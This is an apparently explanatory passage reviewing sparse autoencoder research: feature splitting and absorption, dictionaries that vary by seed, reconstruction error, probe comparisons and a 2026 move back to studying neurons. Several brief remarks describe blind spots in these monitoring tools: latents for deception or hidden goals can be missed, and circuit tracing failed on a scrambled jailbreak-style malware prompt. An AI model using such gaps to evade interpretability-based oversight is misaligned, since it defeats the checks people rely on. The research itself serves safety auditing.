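A feature can break into several latents as the dictionary grows, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. For example, their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for Base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the one of 16,384 had many more.

The three latents turned out to track real distinctions. One responds more to letters and another more to digits. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit implies the next token will not be a digit, and the model can use this in its prediction. The third latent responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

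Splitting has no obvious end. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarizes. In that case, the choice of dictionary size matters little. If there is no such set, the number of latents for a concept depends more on the dictionary than on the model.

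Absorption is harder to notice. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe it as a latent for a general concept failing to activate on more specific cases, where other latents activate instead. Chanin and colleagues named it in 2024, but the Arabic latent had already shown something very similar. In a random sample of text, that latent did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent for Arabic script activated in exactly those places.

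The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "al-" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for Arabic script in general and one for the prefix. Two latents with these directions would each have a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the prefix latent points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the activation alone with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The general latent then stays inactive on "al-", even though it should respond to all Arabic script. TopK and JumpReLU do not remove the incentive, because they also favour one active latent over two.

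More training data does not reliably help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Absorption averaged about 4% after 5 million tokens of training and about 5% after 500 million. These averages are small, but anyone using a latent to watch for deception would need to know which cases it missed.

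Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are a response to both faults. The version that Ghosh and colleagues trained has five nested dictionaries: the first 512, 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680 latents, and the full 16,384. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest has little room for a specialised latent for "al-", so its general latents should have to cover such cases.

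### Different dictionaries for the same model

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only about 30% of the 131,000 latents appeared in both dictionaries. The Arabic latent seems to have been stable, since it recurred even in a separately trained transformer.

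Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur between runs. Two dictionaries may therefore cover the same subspace but divide it into different latents. This is reassuring for someone who only needs the reconstruction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to treat one latent as a part of the model.

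Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. A latent counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference latent.

| SAE design (Gemma-2-2B) | Recovered with 5 million tokens | With 25 million | With 50 million |
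|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smallest budget. A dictionary can thus pass the usual reconstruction test while nearly all of its latents differ from the reference's. Looser matches could be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, the small-budget latent responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

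The percentages rise with more data, which fits Olah's view that the remaining work is engineering. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when two such dictionaries converge, and one of its conditions is that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features. If dictionaries with different features do equally well, more data will not settle which is correct. Researchers would first have to define what makes a dictionary correct, a conceptual problem that was still open in late 2026.

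### Polysemantic latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to replace units that have several meanings with units that have one. Zhang and Wang tested this on over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs. For each latent, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated it strongly. A language model then used the explanation to rank three new texts, with low, medium and high activation, by how strongly they activated the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

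The rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, those that supply the largest share of a dictionary's total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the others. The dominant latents are, if anything, slightly harder to explain, but the difference is small, and Zhang and Wang found no significant deficit for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. The overall failure rate seems more important, since more than a third of the rankings failed even for the less dominant latents, although some of these failures must be due to the language models that wrote and applied the explanations.

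Zhang and Wang also found latents that fire on different words but have almost the same effect on the output. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small research model, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, and only seven times together, so anyone labelling them by what activates them would call them different features. Yet adding either one's direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61.

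High interpretability scores can also be uninformative. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their transformer with shuffled weights, and found mostly latents that responded to single tokens or made little sense. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later work by Heap and colleagues (2026), in which SAEs for randomised models scored about as well as SAEs for trained ones in several settings. A good average score may therefore partly reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model learned.

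### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find a model's features, they should make practical tasks easier. Researchers usually compare them with linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training ones. SAEs should have done well on this task, because a latent for harmful intent ought to carry over to new kinds of prompt. Linear probes also need much less compute. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

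In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also tested SAEs on other tasks, including finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that this pattern occurred repeatedly, and that they had wanted SAEs to do better.

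Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *AxBench*. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They tested how well each method could detect the concept from the model's activations, and how well it could steer the model to bring the concept into its answers while staying fluent and on topic. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2. Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it and uses the result as a direction.

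| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection results partly reflect the quality of the automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. However, 0.917 is barely better than the score from counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model. In steering, SAE latents picked either way beat the linear probe but did far worse than prompting.

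Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is a partial rebuttal. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent. For several forums, the SAE latents then steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. The latents still did worse than prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen consider a somewhat unfair comparison because the developers trained the model to follow prompts. The rebuttal shows that poor labels explain much of the bad steering result. But it relies on tags supplied by people, so it loses some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they needed no labels.

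### Finding what nobody thought to look for

All of these comparisons begin with a known concept. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. Defenders of SAEs therefore argue that the tests miss the method's main use, discovering unknown concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for this view and accept that a reusable vocabulary of latents can support exploration. Wu and colleagues agree that their supervised methods require the concepts in advance, and suggest the two approaches could complement each other.

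The third base64 latent is an example of a feature that researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for. At first, Bricken and colleagues couldn't tell what made it fire. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces in a row, which led them to the rule that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

Many of the faults matter less when sparse autoencoders are used for discovery. A latent produced by splitting or a different seed may still point to something real, and researchers can check it with new examples and interventions on the original model. Finding a latent for a hidden goal would be a reason to investigate a model, but not finding one would be weak evidence that the model has no such goal, because another seed might have produced the latent, or more specialised latents might have absorbed it.

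## The part of a model that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE turns a list of activations x into a reconstruction x̂, and the difference x − x̂ is the part it misses. If the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the reconstruction is (3, 1.5, 0), the difference is (0, 0.5, 1). Researchers call this difference the reconstruction error, or dark matter. They usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activations.

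### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah used the term differently, to mean features so rare that no dictionary had found them. His team had found 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah assumed each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. That suggested at least 100 times as many features, or more than a billion. He thought these rare features might be the vast majority, and that researchers might never find most of them.

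Later in 2024, Engels, Smith and Tegmark used "dark matter" to mean the whole reconstruction error, x − x̂, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

An SAE's reconstruction error can be very different from the share of features missing from its dictionary. Suppose a dictionary lacks a billion rare features, each active on one token in ten billion. Only about one token in ten would contain any of them, so they would add little to the average error, even though they far outnumber the features in the dictionary. Conversely, an SAE with a latent for every feature would still have a large error if it got the latents' values wrong. A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is nearly complete.

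### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

The size of the error doesn't reveal how much it matters to the model. To find out, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. The usual score compares this with the original loss and with the loss when zeros replace the activations:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

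In a hypothetical example, the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.2 with the SAE, and 12 when zeros replace the activations. The SAE recovers 9.8 of the 10 points of loss that zeros add, so it scores 98%. Zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. Some studies use the average activations instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues point out that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

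Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a measure based on effective compute, the training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in effective compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with 10% higher loss needs only 1.1⁻²⁰ of the compute, or about 15%. The SAE in the example, which scores 98% on the other measure, therefore scores about 15% on this one.

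The conversion depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.05, the same rise in loss would correspond to 39% of the compute. Researchers therefore need a reliable scaling curve for the model family they are studying, which makes the measure expensive.

Gao and his co-authors had a curve relating loss to training compute for GPT-4. Their largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. But the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, called this the best reported result he knew of. He guessed that most SAEs would match models trained with 1% to 10% of the original compute, or worse, but most papers did not report what he needed for an exact conversion. Both figures describe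 2024 SAEs and measure the effect of a single SAE at a single layer.

A model trained with a tenth of the compute presumably has most of the same common features, and the features it lacks are mostly rarer or harder to learn. An effective compute of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the SAE captures 10% of the model.

Researchers can also narrow the gap by changing the language model instead of the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model to work better with its SAE. This lowers the loss, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to understand.

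### A floor under the error

If dictionaries were merely too small, the error should approach zero as they grow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs of many sizes and found that it worked substantially better with an added constant, an amount of error that remains however large the dictionary is. They had not been sure that there should be one. With 32 active latents per token, their formula for GPT-4 comes to roughly

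unexplained variance = 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

where n is the number of latents. With 16 million latents, the first term is 0.10 and the total is 0.30. The formula gives 0.25 for a billion latents and 0.22 for a trillion, although these sizes are far beyond anything in the data. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, suggested that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. By this formula, even a trillion would leave over a fifth of the variance unexplained.

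Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 512 lowers the error floor only from 20% to 16%. Autoencoders trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### How much of the error is predictable

Engels et al. studied the error, x − x̂, that SAEs leave when they reconstruct an activation x. They used 329 published SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text. They fitted a linear map from x to the error on 150,000 of these activations and tested it on the rest. The map predicts each coordinate of the error as a weighted sum of the coordinates of x.

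An SAE with no latent for some direction always misses the part of the activation vector along that direction. That part is a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear map can predict it. Other errors are nonlinear. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 1, true values of 0, 0.9 and 3 lead to errors of 0, 0.9 and 0, so the error is not a linear function of the true value.

The linear map predicted about half of the error vector, though this varied from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The squared length of the error was easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activations accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance across the SAEs, and for over 90% in many cases. The map was doing more than correcting for reconstructions that were too small, since that would have made the predicted error point in nearly the same direction as x, and their cosine similarity was only around 0.5.

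Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but in the middle layers the improvement came almost entirely from the linear part. At a fixed sparsity, the nonlinear part in those layers stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, while in other layers it shrank slightly. The same tokens also stayed difficult, so a small SAE's error on a token predicted a larger SAE's error well.

Engels and colleagues explain this by dividing the error into three parts: features missing from the dictionary, a dense component that no sparse dictionary can capture, and mistakes that the SAE introduces in features it does have. They propose that the linear error is mostly the first two and the nonlinear error mostly the third. To check this, they used SAE outputs as artificial activations with known features and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts tracked the noise,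 with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed in another simulation with random directions as features, so the division depends on real features being arranged like the SAE's latents.

Training new SAEs on each kind of error gave some evidence that the two differ. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small. Both kinds of error also affected the model, since adding either back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that error's size.

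Engels and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search for the best combination of latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if the SAE's own mistakes cause the nonlinear error, they must be mostly in the dictionary rather than in the choice of latents.

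The second remedy used SAEs on the components that feed into the layer to predict the error. These SAEs predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. The layer's own SAE output predicted half of the nonlinear error, but this result is less impressive because the definition of nonlinear error already includes that output.

### Errors in circuits

Reconstruction errors are a particular problem for anyone tracing a computation through several layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced computations using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with a transcoder system of up to 10 million latents. The modified model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least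 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, researchers added back what the latents had missed as "error nodes". The outputs then matched the original model's exactly, but only because of these nodes. An error node has outputs but no inputs, so researchers can't trace a computation back past it.

The paper scores its graphs in two ways. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from latents rather than errors. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four.

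Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt, written in scrambled capital letters, that asked for malware. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual prompts, so the method may fail on the prompts that safety auditors most need to understand.

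The errors also seem to contain information that the model uses. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, from the training programme AI Safety Camp, examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the error nodes in the residual stream damaged the circuit much more than removing those in the MLP and attention layers. Copying in the error nodes from a prompt whose subject differed in number made the other verb form more likely.

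The write-up suggests that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers. A commenter proposed a more mundane explanation, that removing the errors gives later layers unfamiliar inputs and makes them malfunction. The commenter agreed that the copying result weakens this explanation, but the malfunction could still account for part of the effect. Nobody in the discussion had yet tested whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible.

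### Four explanations

The main explanations for the reconstruction error make different predictions. More than one could be right.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The dictionary is too small | The error approaches zero as the dictionary grows, and what remains contains recognisable features |
| Some features are not single directions | The error falls most slowly where the activations form curved or many-dimensional shapes |
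| Some signals are dense, meaning active on most inputs | The error has a floor, and a separate channel for the dense signals removes it |
| The theory of features is wrong | No sparse dictionary captures the rest, but some other description might |

### Too small a dictionary

Dictionaries lack some features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, looked for the missing ones by training specialised SAEs. They used a small set of examples on one subject, such as toxic language, to retrieve related text from the model's training data, then fine-tuned a general SAE on that text. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that this kind of targeted training improves access to rare concepts.

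This supports Olah's view that ordinary SAEs miss rare features, but it provides little information about the reconstruction error on ordinary text, where such features rarely occur. The method also requires choosing a subject in advance, as a linear probe does. The floor in the scaling results and the constant nonlinear error both suggest that larger dictionaries alone will not be enough.

### Features that are not single directions

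A circular feature, such as the day of the week, takes up two dimensions. Anthropic does not regard this as a serious threat to its approach. In a note on the subject, Olah distinguishes between features being one-dimensional and features being linear, meaning that they add together and become stronger by scaling up. Most existing methods would need little change if features had several dimensions. But if features weren't linear, he wrote, researchers would be "back to the drawing board".

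SAEs have trouble even with a feature whose values lie on a circle in a two-dimensional linear subspace. If the values are spread evenly around the circle and the SAE uses only one latent at a time, the best reconstruction from four evenly spaced latents leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. Eight latents leave 5%, and 16 leave about 1%. Four would be enough for a perfect reconstruction if two could be active at once, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that covering it with more latents could slightly lower the training loss. A larger dictionary may therefore use its extra latents on features it already covers instead of rare ones it lacks.

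This gets much worse in higher dimensions, because halving the spacing between latents takes twice as many latents on a circle but about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional surface.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such shapes explain how real SAEs scale, using 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how many dimensions the activations vary in locally and how strongly they curve. These two estimates predicted how quickly the error fell with dictionary size in layers left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse.

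Dimension and curvature rise together in real models, so Zaher and his co-authors also built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary them separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

This is good evidence that shape affects how SAEs scale. The evidence that it causes the floor in language models is weaker, because Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor for only six layers, three in each model. In both models, the layers with more dimensions and more curvature had higher floors, but with so few layers, this could easily be a coincidence.

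### Dense signals

An SAE cannot efficiently represent a signal that is active on nearly every token and spread over many directions. The simplest case is a single very strong direction. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so they explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance in the remaining directions.

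When the dominant direction bypassed the SAE through a separate channel, the error in the other directions fell by 33.9% in this model, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. A single dominant direction therefore causes little of the error in most of these models. The experiment does not rule out a dense signal spread over many directions, which is closer to what Engels and colleagues had in mind.

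Strong activations can also make an SAE look worse than it is. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens account for essentially all the error. These tokens have activations ten to a hundred times larger than those of any other token. The total error in those layers is therefore almost no guide to how well the SAE handles ordinary text.

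### A wrong theory of features

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith questioned the assumption behind SAEs that everything in a model is a sum of sparse features. Engels and colleagues read him as arguing that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks represent some features as directions. If only the weaker claim is true, the rest of the activations might have no sparse description.

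One of Engels and colleagues' own results favours the standard theory that activations are sums of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. If so, a weighted sum of the activations should predict their squared length, and it did so almost perfectly. The same method predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error noticeably less well.

Reconstruction may also be the wrong goal. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who separated out the part of a concept's representation that most affects which words the model will produce. This part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have replicated this, but it shows how an SAE could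 explain over 90% of the variance and still miss the part that most affects the output.

*ReSAE* (2026) reports a milder version of the same mismatch. Its SAEs are trained on the part of the activations that a linear map can't predict. They explain less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but the model predicts text better with them than with ordinary SAEs when several layers are replaced at once.

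An SAE can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 known features. The result may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features lacked the correlations and hierarchy of real ones, and another design recovered nearly all of them. But the test means that researchers do not necessarily understand the part of a model that an SAE reconstructs.

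A better theory would need to describe what SAEs miss. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes dividing the space of activations into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than this method in every comparison, and the method did badly on activations from regions that were rare in its training data. By late 2026, no alternative had clearly accounted for what SAEs miss, and some researchers had proposed giving up learned dictionaries and going back to individual neurons.

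## The return to neurons in 2026

Nick Cammarata made the best-known call to return to neurons, though he had earlier helped turn the field away from them with the car circuit he and Chris Olah found. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that networks do not represent unrelated concepts in shared neurons. If so, researchers can study neurons and circuits directly, without first training an SAE to separate the concepts.

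Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks.

### Rereading the original examples

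Olah and colleagues had used computer-generated images to rule out the possibility that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects a visual property shared by cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it does detect one, a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press report on the essay, the neuron also responds to the pointed face of a fox and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

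On this account, the generated images were misleading. The program adjusts an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, and it can do so in ways that no real photograph would. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the program easily adds whiskers and fur, even for a neuron that responds only to shape. Cammarata's team constrained the program so that activations built up more as they do on real photographs. They looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

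A V shape fits most of the known examples, though cat legs, which also excited the neuron, match it less obviously than cat faces do. Fitting known examples is also the weakest grade of evidence. The work on curve detectors suggests a stronger test. If the neuron detects V shapes, plain drawings of a V should excite it, and a cat's face edited to remove the V should not.

The car circuit, in which a car detector feeds several apparent dog detectors, has been reinterpreted similarly. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team traced the circuit again, cut some of its connections and found that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so the images generated for these neurons were full of dogs. A car seen from the front activates them for the same reason a dog does.

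The superposition interpretation also requires some later neuron to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination". This is the most important claim in the reinterpretation, because the two interpretations are otherwise quite similar. Leiphone describes the car's signal continuing through the front-facing neurons and then dividing between later circuits for cars and for dogs. Those circuits need some information that distinguishes a car from a dog. If it came from the pattern across the front-facing neurons, the network would be doing much of what *Zoom In* described, whatever the individual neurons are called.

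### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires offshoots during training, and these acquire offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

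*Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, introduced the idea in a subsection, but he had not yet watched neurons develop over training. He has since done so, and reports the same pattern everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, which seemed to be spreading into neighbouring concepts.

Superposition and recursive generalization differ on whether the things that share a neuron are related. Under superposition, the network can pair cars with dogs or with teapots, as long as the paired things rarely appear together. Many pairings would work about equally well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the one that training happens to produce. Under recursive generalization, the pairing developed through a series of steps that each make sense, and a researcher can recover those steps.

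However, a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. If it had ended up responding to taxis or tennis balls, the explanation would have been just as easy to write. Seeing the steps occur in order during training is much better evidence than working backwards from a finished neuron.

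### Retraining InceptionV1

The retrained networks are stronger evidence than the rereadings. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

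This is close to the intervention test needed for a puzzle about a general pattern. If a shortage of neurons had made the last layer illegible, a network of the same size should have stayed illegible. Better tools can't be the whole explanation either, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. The main weakness is that the people proposing the theory also judge what counts as "easily interpretable".

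Cammarata also trained versions that differ in size by a factor of 300, and found them broadly legible at every scale. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while different kinds have their own neurons in the large ones. In the most extreme case Leiphone describes, Cammarata's team cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 before training the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were still legible, and one combined ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

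This need not contradict the toy models of superposition. When those networks were short of dimensions, features shared them only if the features were rare, and curves are common in photographs. A neuron for curves at any angle looks more like the averaging arrangement that Tom McGrath found for common, important features. The experiment is therefore evidence against superposition in layers that handle common shapes, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store huge numbers of facts that each come up once in millions of words.

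### Counting poles in Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons described earlier never output a negative number, but neurons in Qwen3-32B and most other recent language models can. Each of these neurons computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and combines them:

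activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, equal to g / (1 + e^−g). It is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of u give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3.

The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. This adds some amount of w when the activation is positive (the positive pole) and subtracts some when it is negative (the negative pole), so the neuron can do quite different things at its two poles. Such a neuron is polysemantic when counted as one unit, even though each pole has only one job. In InceptionV1, where ReLU removes negative values, the negative pole just means the inputs that push the neuron's sum down.

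In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Superposition predicts poles with two clear but unrelated jobs, and these figures leave almost no room for them. His team found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and standards, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% does not measure any single improvement.

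He warns against relying on the exact numbers. They depend on how deep in the network one looks, on what counts as one thing (the same idiom in two languages, for example) and most of all on whether one includes weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a strict count would give it several functions instead of one. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that his team examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. He removed the overall score from the essay at one point, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

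### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Cammarata and McGrath are both co-authors.

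They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at every step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If this holds generally, researchers can ignore most of the weak activations that make neurons look messy.

Under the two illustrative scaling exponents used earlier for SAEs, the 2.9% rise corresponds to training the model with 56% or 75% of the compute. That is a noticeable loss, though much smaller than with OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4, which corresponded to 10% of the compute. The comparison is rough because the models are different and keeping a neuron's real activation is easier than reconstructing it.

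Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons caused the activation and how later ones used the output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that even these have only a few modes.

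Grouping by use avoids some arguments about meaning, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether two texts are about the same thing, but it needs a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Tigges and colleagues include random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons, as baselines in their analysis of neurons' computations. This matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions can look about as coherent as neurons. If random directions also divided into a few tidy modes, the tidiness would come from the text or the method rather than from anything special about neurons.

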